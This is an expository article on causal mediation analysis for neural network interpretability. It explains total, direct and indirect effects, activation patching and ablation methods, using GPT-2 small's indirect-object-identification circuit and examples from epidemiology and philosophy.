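# Direct, indirect and total effects of interventions on neural network components

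## Why changing one component changes what the others do

One way to find out what a part of a neural network does is to change that part and measure the effect on the network's output. There are several kinds of effect because the parts compute one after another, so changing an early part alters what later parts receive. The *total effect* includes every later response. A *direct effect* leaves out some or all of those responses, and an *indirect effect* is the portion that passes through a chosen later part. These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing a cause's influence among the routes it takes to an outcome. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the method's spread in this field to 2020 work by Vig and colleagues, who scored the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads.

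This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. A *component* is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Much of the best-studied evidence is about attention heads, which are between these two in size.

### From a prompt to a score

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They assign every token in their vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for being the next token. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities so that the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the difference is 1, the token with the higher logit is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

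At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and each layer then adds something to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after the last layer is

final stream = h₀ + Σₖ [ Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ) ]

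Here h₀ is the embedding, hₖ₋₁ is the stream as layer k receives it, and h′ₖ is the stream after layer k's attention heads add their output.

An attention head carries information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines the weight for that key's position. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that the weight at that word's position is large. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) passes the vector at each position separately through a hidden layer of neurons.

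Two further steps lead from the final stream to the logits. Layer normalization centers the vector and divides it by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, then yields each token's logit as a dot product. Leaving aside the centering and some learned constants, a component with output c contributes

c · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

to the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", where s is the divisor from the normalization. These contributions add up, which makes a transformer look easy to take apart.

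The components still depend on one another in both formulas. Each attention and MLP term in the sum is a function of the stream produced by earlier terms, so changing one term changes the inputs to later ones. The divisor s depends on the whole final vector, so an intervention that changes the size of that vector rescales the contributions of all the other components, including those that ran earlier. Barez and colleagues treat normalization as a simple rescaling for a fixed input, which is reasonable as long as nobody intervenes.

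### A task with two candidate answers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the natural continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. This sentence-completion task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and researchers still use it to try out new methods. One way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

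Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary" over "John", and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of cases. The right name's average probability was 49 percent, since other words can follow "gave a drink to". This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores success on the single expected token, reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model and task. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it does not change when an intervention raises or lowers both logits by the same amount.

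### Patching and ablation

*Patching* a component means replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs, with its activation from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which uses two prompts. The *clean prompt* is the one under study, and the *corrupted prompt* is a matching prompt with the relevant information changed, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt, overwriting one head's output with the stored value and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. The researcher then measures the new logit difference. A sweep repeats this for every head.

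*Noising* puts corrupted values into a clean run to find components necessary for the clean behavior. *Denoising* puts clean values into a corrupted run to find components whose clean values are enough to restore that behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods can identify different components.

The corrupted prompt determines what patching can detect, because a component whose activation is the same on both prompts will show no effect. Changing the names, for example, would not reveal a head that detects only that the text is in English. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so patching traces how the model tracks which name is the indirect object. Changing it to "Alice" leaves no repeated name, so patching traces how the model detects the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these to explore, and changing all the names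 to confirm that a proposed set of components is complete.

*Ablation* replaces an activation with a value intended to remove its information. The simplest value is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and preferred mean ablation, taking the mean over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. This mean keeps what those prompts share, such as the presence of a name at a certain position, but removes which name it is and whether it has occurred before. A mean over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

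### The heads involved

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with interventions of this kind and identified 26 heads in seven groups. They call the result a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections that is responsible for a behavior. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".

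| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and produce a similar signal by that route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
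| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little normally; as a group, supply "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe includes attention heads but no MLPs. When they ablated the MLPs one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the ablated MLP was the first. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the model could not do the task at all. Someone who had tried only single ablations would have concluded that almost no MLP mattered.

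### Fixed functions, changing contributions

Philosophers of science use the term "modularity" for the independence of a system's parts. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, calls a system modular if one could, at least in principle, change the behavior of one component without interfering with the behavior of the others. "Behavior" here means the rule that governs a component, and Woodward's examples show that what a component does can change while its rule stays the same. When a block slides down a ramp, the friction on it equals a coefficient times the force pressing it against the surface. Weaker gravity reduces that force and therefore the friction, but the rule connecting them is the same. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a repressor protein switches off certain enzyme genes. A mutation that disables the repressor leaves those genes on permanently without changing how they work.

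A transformer is modular in Woodward's sense by construction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents a small network as the equations H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. Patching H₁ replaces its value for one run. The functions f₂ and f₃ stay the same because the trained weights fix them, but H₂ and Y change because H₂ is computed from H₁ and Y from H₂. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) states more generally that an intervention alters one mechanism and leaves all the others unchanged, while its effects propagate downstream.

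"Modular" could also mean that each component's *contribution to the answer* stays the same when another component changes. Transformers are not modular in this sense, and a made-up example with two heads shows why. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds half of the amount by which the running total falls short of 4. With A in place, the shortfall is 1, so B adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. Without A, the shortfall is 4, so B adds 2, for a total of 2. Removing A lowers the total by 1.5, only half of what A contributed, because B adds more when A is gone, even though B's rule is the same.

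In one experiment on the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers' weights had not changed, but they now attended to "John" and copied it. The S-inhibition heads influence the answer by changing what the name movers attend to and copy.

Removing the name movers causes a different kind of response, which offsets so much of the damage that the logit difference drops by only about 5 percent. Researchers call such a response *compensation* or self-repair. Backup heads in later layers no longer receive the name movers' output and contribute more to "Mary", while the negative name movers push against "Mary" less. One of them, head 10.7, even ends up slightly favoring "Mary". Backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot change their output in response, because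 no name mover is in an earlier layer. They still count as backup heads because Wang and colleagues chose the group for its influence after the removal, whether or not a head's output had changed.

*Interpretability in the Wild* left the mechanism unexplained. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained part of it by studying head 10.7 across GPT-2's whole training distribution. The head lowers a token's logit if earlier components predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. Removing the components that predict "Mary" therefore leaves the head less to suppress. "Pushes against the right answer" describes head 10.7 only while the name movers are working. By Woodward's standard, "suppresses what earlier components already predict" is the better description because it still holds after they are removed.

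Such dependence can be expected everywhere in a transformer because of its structure. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream gives information a route around every component to later layers. After a patch, the later layers therefore receive the patched component's output from the corrupted prompt along with information from the clean prompt that bypassed the component. They combine the two nonlinearly, so how much the patch matters depends on what else is in the stream.

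### Choosing what may respond

The measured effect of changing a component also includes the reactions of everything after it, which can make the component seem more or less important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The region seems more essential than it is because silencing it suddenly disturbs circuits downstream. In GPT-2, by contrast, compensation makes the name movers seem less important than they are.

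An experimenter can keep later components from reacting by holding them at the values they had in the unaltered run. In the method of *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), each run patches some components, pins others at stored values and leaves the rest free to recompute. The method is motivated by a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw appears to make no difference until one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. The IOI heads follow the same pattern. When everything downstream is free to respond, the backup name movers score 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Few would accept that ranking as a description of the intact model. When the method averages over runs that pin various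 downstream components, the name movers score 1.16 and the backup name movers 0.60.

Holding every other component fixed can also mislead. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so an experimenter who held the name movers fixed would miss most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. Anyone who intervenes on a component therefore has to decide, before measuring, which other components can respond and which stay fixed.

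## Defining the effects

Interpretability researchers borrowed their definitions of direct, indirect and total effects from epidemiologists and philosophers. Those fields had to decide what may respond to an intervention long before language models were studied this way, because drugs also act by several routes at once. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) drew the main distinctions for epidemiology, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave them a general form that also covers systems in which the effects of the parts do not simply add up.

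### A pill with two effects

Philosophers usually discuss these distinctions with an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, by producing a certain chemical in the blood. Pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pills prevent pregnancy. Among fertile, sexually active women under 35 who do not smoke, this protection outweighs the harm, so the pills lower the overall risk. It seems right to say both that the pills cause thrombosis and that they prevent it.

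*A Tale of Two Effects* (Hitchcock, 2001) resolves the apparent contradiction by separating two concepts. The *net effect* of the pill is its influence by all routes together, which in this group prevents clots. A *component effect* is its influence along one route, and the route that bypasses pregnancy promotes clots. "Component" here means part of an effect, as a component force is part of a net force, not part of a network.

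Whether the net effect or a component effect matters depends on the decision. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, imagines a woman at high risk of pregnancy who refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. Her reasoning is mistaken, since the pill's net effect would be to lower her risk of thrombosis. But a manufacturer looking for a safer pill cannot dismiss the problem by pointing to the net effect, because a new formula might eliminate the harmful component effect.

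There is a similar choice with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them reduces the logit difference only slightly. This small drop is the right figure for predicting how the model will perform without them, but a poor guide to how the intact model produces "Mary".

In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger finds two gaps in Hitchcock's account and uses Pearl's definitions to fill them. Isolating the route that bypasses pregnancy requires holding pregnancy at some value, but Hitchcock does not say which. Hitchcock also does not say how the component effects relate to the net effect.

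### Total and direct effects

Suppose a component has activation c in the unaltered run, and an intervention changes it to c′. For any activation a of this component, let D(a) be the state that the downstream components reach without further intervention. Let Y(a, d) be the output, such as the logit difference, when the component has activation a and the downstream components are in state d. The output of the unaltered run is therefore Y(c, D(c)).

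The *total effect* lets everything downstream respond:

total effect = Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c, D(c))

This is Hitchcock's net effect in another notation. A negative value means that the intervention lowers the output.

The *natural direct effect* changes the component but leaves the downstream components as they were:

natural direct effect = Y(c′, D(c)) − Y(c, D(c))

The *controlled direct effect* holds them in a state d that the experimenter chooses:

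controlled direct effect at d = Y(c′, d) − Y(c, d)

There is a separate controlled direct effect for every choice of d, so the number means little unless d comes with it.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin. If the aspirin stays at zero, adding the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at a working dose, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

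The two effects are useful for different decisions. A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs the controlled direct effect at each dose of aspirin. Now suppose the drug causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the manufacturer is considering removing this side effect. Patients would still take whatever aspirin they take for other reasons, in amounts that vary from patient to patient. To predict how well the new drug would work, the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect, averaged over patients.

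On a single prompt, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at d = D(c). Over a set of prompts, the average natural direct effect can differ from a controlled direct effect. An experimenter measures natural direct effects by freezing the later heads at the values they had on each prompt, and a controlled direct effect by freezing them at their average over all the prompts. Weinberger makes the same point about people, that two populations with the same average value of the mediator can have different direct effects.

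A component has a natural direct effect on the next-word prediction only if it writes to the position where the model makes that prediction. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, when all the later heads are frozen, nothing can move the component's output to another position. In the IOI task, the model makes its prediction at the last word of the prompt. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", so they can influence the answer only through later heads.

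### Indirect effects and interaction

Freezing cannot isolate an indirect effect. Holding the downstream components still blocks the routes that run through them, but the direct route has nothing on it to hold. For this reason Pearl defines no controlled indirect effect. Pearl's solution is to leave the component alone and move the downstream components to the state they would have reached if it had changed. One can do this with the component at either of its two values, which gives two indirect effects:

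indirect effect with the component at c = Y(c, D(c′)) − Y(c, D(c))

indirect effect with the component at c′ = Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c′, D(c))

The *interaction effect* is the second minus the first:

interaction effect = Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c′, D(c)) − Y(c, D(c′)) + Y(c, D(c))

Regrouping the same four terms gives the direct effect with the downstream components at D(c′) minus the direct effect with them at D(c). The interaction effect therefore measures both how much the indirect effect depends on the component and how much the direct effect depends on the downstream state.

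Compensation can occur without interaction. In the earlier example of heads A and B, removing A has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +1.5, but the interaction effect is zero because the output is A + B. An extra 1.5 from B raises the output by 1.5 whether or not A is present. Interaction can occur only if the output combines A and B in some way other than addition.

### A worked example

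Suppose now that the output is

Y = A + B − 0.5AB, with B = max(0, 1.5 − A)

B is a backup that becomes active when A falls below 1.5, and the product term makes A and B partly redundant. The intervention lowers A from 2 to 0, which raises B from 0 to 1.5. Combining both values of A with both values of B gives four possible runs:

| | B at 0 | B at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A at 2 | Y = 2 | Y = 2 |
| A at 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1.5 |

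The unaltered run is at the top left. An ordinary ablation of A, with B free to respond, gives the run at the bottom right. The other two runs occur only if the experimenter overrides B. All the effects are differences between these cells:

| Effect of moving A from 2 to 0 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.5 − 2 | −0.5 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Controlled direct effect, B held at 0 | 0 − 2 | −2 |
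| Controlled direct effect, B held at 1.5 | 1.5 − 2 | −0.5 |
| Indirect effect, A at 2 | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Indirect effect, A at 0 | 1.5 − 0 | +1.5 |
| Interaction effect | 1.5 − 0 − 2 + 2 | +1.5 |

The total effect of A is 0.5, but its natural direct effect is 2, the entire output of the unaltered run. The two indirect effects also differ, because of the product term. When A is 2, increasing B by 1.5 adds 1.5 through the B term and subtracts 1.5 through the product term, so the output does not change. When A is 0, the product term is zero, so the output rises by the full 1.5.

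The parts add up to the total in two ways. One can start with the natural direct effect and add the indirect effect with A already at 0:

−2 + 1.5 = −0.5

Or one can start with the indirect effect while A is still at 2, and add the direct effect with B already at 1.5:

0 + (−0.5) = −0.5

In the table of runs, these are two paths from the top left cell to the bottom right one, either down and then across or across and then down. Adding only the first step of each path gives −2 + 0 = −2, which is four times the actual loss. The difference is the interaction effect, and including it gives the correct total, −2 + 0 + 1.5 = −0.5.

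The 1.5 arises only when A is removed and B responds, so it can't be assigned to either route alone. Weinberger describes a different kind of interaction, in which either of two routes would be enough to bring about the outcome. Adding the separate effect of each route then counts the same outcome twice.

The controlled direct effect depends on the value at which B is held. With B held at b, moving A from 2 to 0 changes the output by b − 2, so if the experimenter holds B at 3, removing A raises the output by 1. This follows from the formula, but B never reaches 3 by itself in either run, so the result is of little help in understanding what the ablation does.

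It also shows why subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect is unreliable for finding an indirect effect. Naimi et al. (2014) restrict this subtraction to cases without interaction between the cause and the mediator. Here the subtraction would give −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, a harmful indirect effect, although B's response to the removal of A is entirely helpful.

### One name for two quantities

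Researchers largely agree on what a natural direct effect is, although some call it the *pure* direct effect. But they use the term "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl uses it for the effect (0 in the example) with the cause held at its original value. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the effect (+1.5) with the cause at its new value. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls Pearl's quantity the *pure indirect effect*. They adopt VanderWeele's usage, as do Chen and Lin (2025) in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*.

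Weinberger avoids the clash with a different pair of words. A *sufficient* effect starts from the unaltered system and adds the change along one route only. A *necessary* effect starts from the fully altered system and asks what the change along one route contributed to it. The names line up as follows:

| Difference | In the example | Pearl | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Weinberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
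| Y(c′, D(c)) − Y(c, D(c)) | −2 | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect | Sufficient direct effect |
| Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c, D(c′)) | −0.5 | Minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change | – | Necessary direct effect |
| Y(c, D(c′)) − Y(c, D(c)) | 0 | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Sufficient indirect effect |
| Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c′, D(c)) | +1.5 | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | Natural indirect effect | Necessary indirect effect |

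The entries about reverse changes come from a theorem by Pearl. The total effect of moving from c to c′ equals the natural direct effect of that move minus the natural indirect effect of moving back from c′ to c. In the example, the move back takes B from 1.5 to 0 while A stays at 0, which changes the output by −1.5. The total is −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5, as before. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of the original move.

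VanderWeele's convention includes the interaction effect in the natural indirect effect, so the natural direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect. In Pearl's convention, they sum to the total only if the interaction effect is zero. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking the value at which the cause is held fixed in its formula for the indirect effect.

### The prompt or the component as the cause

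A larger source of confusion is that interpretability papers differ on what the cause is. Suppose a researcher patches a corrupted value into head 9.9 of GPT-2 small during a clean IOI run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the prompt as the cause and head 9.9 as a mediator. Since the corruption enters only through the head, the change in output is the *indirect effect* of the prompt through head 9.9. McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause and the prompt as a fixed background condition. Under their definitions, the same run measures the *total effect* of changing the head's activation, since everything after the head can change in response. The experiment is the same under both approaches, and they give the same number apart from a possible change of sign.

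"Direct effect" is more confusing, because it refers to two different quantities. If the prompt is the cause, the direct effect is the prompt's influence through every route that bypasses head 9.9, including routes through the other heads in its layer and routes around them. If head 9.9 is the cause, the direct effect is what the head itself contributes to the logits when nothing after it responds. A small direct effect of the first kind means that the rest of the network makes little difference to the answer when the head's value stays fixed, which would suggest that the head is very important. A small direct effect of the second kind means that the head's own contribution to the logits has little bearing on the answer, which is compatible with the head having no importance at all.

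The two approaches also describe noising and denoising differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Denoising then holds the prompt at its baseline and yields the pure indirect effect, while noising holds it at the clean value and yields VanderWeele's natural indirect effect. Someone who sees corruption as the intervention could equally take the clean prompt as the baseline, which would swap the two labels. For head 9.9, the effect is 0.29 with noising but 2.58 with denoising.

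If we treat the component as the cause, both runs measure its total effect, one on the clean prompt and the other on the corrupted prompt. The results disagree because the same change in a head's activation has a larger effect on one prompt than on the other.

Even within one approach, the description of an effect can differ from its formula. McGrath and colleagues describe the indirect effect of a component as everything that flows from it to the output except by the direct route. Computing this requires D(c′), the state that the downstream components reach on the same prompt after the component has changed. Their formula instead takes the downstream values from a run on a different prompt. Every component processes the other prompt in that run, so the downstream values include changes that never passed through the component in question. The formula matches the description only if the component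 is the only route by which the difference between the prompts reaches the downstream components.

In the remaining definitions, the cause is the component unless the prompt is named as the cause. Patching a component while letting all later computation respond therefore measures that component's total effect.

### Why patients need assumptions that networks do not

In the term Y(c′, D(c)), the component has changed, but the downstream components are as they would have been if it had not. The term therefore combines two situations that exclude each other. In a clinical trial, the equivalent would be the outcome for a patient who takes the drug and the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

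Ordinary randomized trials cannot measure this quantity, for two reasons. The first is that randomizing the treatment does not randomize the mediator. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (Faleh, Morelli and Brandt, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that wants to know whether a banner raises spending by making customers more engaged. The shop can decide at random who sees the banner, but engagement and spending may both depend on things it cannot record, such as whether other people are in the room.

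The other reason would remain even if the experimenter could also randomize the mediator. That experiment would measure controlled direct effects, which are the effects of the drug at each fixed dose of aspirin. To measure the natural direct effect, the experimenter has to give each treated patient the dose of aspirin that patient would have taken if untreated. Pearl notes that finding this dose would require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Robins and Greenland showed that if only the treatment is randomized, even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

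The usual remedy is to assume *cross-world independence*. Chen and Lin state it for people with similar measured background characteristics: the outcome a person would have under one treatment, at a given value of the mediator, must be statistically independent of the value their mediator would take under the other treatment. The assumption would fail if, say, the patients who take aspirin even without the drug had some unrecorded condition that also changed how well the drug worked. No experiment can refute it, because nobody can observe a person's outcome under one treatment together with their mediator value under the other.

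With this assumption, and in the simplest case where no common causes confuse the comparison, Pearl derives

natural direct effect = Σ_z [ E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x\*, z) ] · P(z | x\*)

Here x is the new treatment, x\* is the original one, z is a value of the mediator, and E is an average. The bracket is the controlled direct effect at z. The formula averages these effects, weighting each by how often that value of the mediator occurs under the original treatment. It requires no information about how any individual would have behaved in the situation that did not happen. According to Chen and Lin, without the cross-world assumption the data determine only an upper and a lower bound.

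*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops an alternative that defines direct effects by interventions that someone could in principle carry out. As Chen and Lin describe it, this approach splits the treatment into two parts, one that acts on the mediator and one that acts on the outcome by other routes. A future trial could then give people one part without the other, which makes the assumptions testable. But Chen and Lin prove that, without further assumptions that no trial can verify, the resulting indirect effect can differ from zero even when the treatment does not work through the mediator in any person.

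Researchers can measure Y(c′, D(c)) directly in a network, which they cannot do in patients. They run the model once and store the downstream values D(c). They then run it again on the same prompt, set the component to c′, and overwrite every downstream component with its stored value. The output of this second run is Y(c′, D(c)). The weights are the same in both runs, and the first run does not affect the second. McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties of causal analysis in networks are almost the opposite of the usual ones. Researchers know the causal structure completely and can read or change any variable, but the variables are extremely numerous and have no obvious meaning.

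Some networks also rule out hidden common causes by design. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, built one whose input can affect the output only through a set of vectors, each representing a concept such as "climb" or "dive" in a flight controller. The network's wiring satisfies conditions on the mediator and the outcome that a study of patients would have to assume.

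A computed effect is exact for the prompt used, but the researcher still has to judge how well it generalizes to other prompts. The mixed state in Y(c′, D(c)) may also be unlike any state the network would enter in normal use.

### What the definitions do about non-modularity

The philosopher Ellery Eells doubted that effects along separate routes were worth discussing. According to Weinberger, Eells accepted that the pill would affect thrombosis differently in women whose chance of pregnancy it did not alter, but denied that this was relevant to women in whom it works by both routes. One could object to freezing on the same grounds, since a network with its later heads frozen no longer behaves as the intact network does.

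Weinberger replies that the intervention on the mediator does not have to be arbitrary, because it can make the mediator behave as it would under the original equations if the treatment had not changed. The same equations then describe both the ordinary case and the case with the mediator held fixed, and the two cases differ only in what each route transmits. This reply applies well to natural direct effects in a network, where D(c) is the state that the network itself produced from the prompt. It gives less support to controlled direct effects. For example, setting the later heads to zero may put them in a state that the network's own functions would never produce.

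Stating what stays fixed also gives definite answers where non-modularity seemed to rule them out. In the worked example, A's contribution has no single value because it depends on B. But with B held at 0, changing A from 2 to 0 changes the output by −2, whatever B would have done if left free. In Woodward's terms, this result follows from the rule that turns A and B into an output, and the intervention does not change that rule.

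The direct effect still depends on the value of B. It is −2 with B at 0 and −0.5 with B at 1.5, and a researcher who wants both numbers has to measure each separately. If each of ten downstream components can be at its original or its altered value, the same change has 1,024 direct effects. Weinberger therefore warns against reading a direct and an indirect effect as two routes' shares of the total. When the routes interact, their contributions cannot be fully separated. Each effect describes how one route would pass on a particular change if the others did not.

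Removing the dependence itself would mean changing the network. Rountree and colleagues try to do this during training by penalizing the gap between the effect of switching on all the concept vectors together and the sum of the effects of switching on each one alone. To the extent that this works, a concept's contribution in this sense no longer depends on which other concepts are active.

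## Measuring the total effect of a component

The total effect is the easiest of these effects to measure because it requires only ordinary patching. The experimenter chooses pairs of matched prompts and a metric, which is a number calculated from the model's output. For each pair, the experimenter stores the component's activation c′ from one prompt, patches it into a run on the other, and lets everything downstream recompute. The patched run gives Y(c′, D(c′)), and the same run without the patch gives Y(c, D(c)). The total effect is the average difference between these two values across the pairs.

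As in the IOI task, the result depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation reveals those that detect the language.

### What to measure, and where

The logit difference compares only two chosen answers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used the log probability of the correct token instead. They point out that the choice of wrong answer may not mean much when a prompt has several plausible continuations. However, the log probability also falls when a patch makes an unrelated token more likely.

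Averaging over prompts can hide a component's effects. If a component raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging reveals the effect but discards its direction. Kramár and colleagues also found components that responded to only one name, so their effects were large on a few prompts but small on average.

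Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. Patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position replaces everything that earlier components wrote there. A large effect shows that the relevant information passes through that point, but not which component put it there. Patching single heads or neurons narrows down the source. One can also separately patch a head's query or key, which changes where the head attends, or its value, which changes what it copies.

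Every component runs at every position in the text, so the experimenter must also decide where to patch. In the IOI task, the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John" and the S-inhibition heads at the last word. Patching a head at all positions at once would not show this, but patching each position separately multiplies the number of experiments. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, each of which would need its own run.

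The results also depend on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda find that noising tends to flag many components and denoising tends to flag few, and that both tendencies are weaker when the prompts differ in only one respect.

### What to put in the component's place

Replacing an activation can harm a model's performance in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value, which may carry false information or conflict with other components' outputs. If a name mover's output for "Mary" is replaced with its output for "Alice", the model loses the information about "Mary" (deletion), and the new value pushes it toward predicting "Alice" (spoofing).

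The usual replacement values differ in how much spoofing they risk:

- **Zero** may lie far outside the component's normal range, which makes it a large dose of intervention.
- **The mean** is usually closer, but may still be a value that the component never takes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example of Nanda's in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the center of the circle.
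- **A resampled value**, from a randomly chosen prompt, is one that the component does take, but it may contradict everything else in the current run.
- **A counterfactual value**, from a matched prompt, contradicts less because the two prompts share most of their words. Someone has to devise the matching prompts for each task, however.

Some early studies instead corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise, because the model can recover the right answer with slightly less.

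Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average of Loss(model with the component set to a, intact model)

The average is over the prompts of the task, and the loss measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than a\*. This includes random replacements, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from particular values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

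They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the IOI task:

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
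| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was therefore avoidable without giving the model any information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute this avoidable damage to spoofing. Zero ablation performs worst on both measures.

Optimal ablation fits the constant to the task's own prompts, so the constant can preserve a signal that all the prompts share, just as a mean over the IOI prompts can. A component that only signals that a name is repeated would then have no measured effect. Optimal ablation is therefore better for estimating how well a model could do a task without a component's prompt-specific information, while counterfactual patching is better for tracing a particular piece of information.

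### Gender bias in GPT-2

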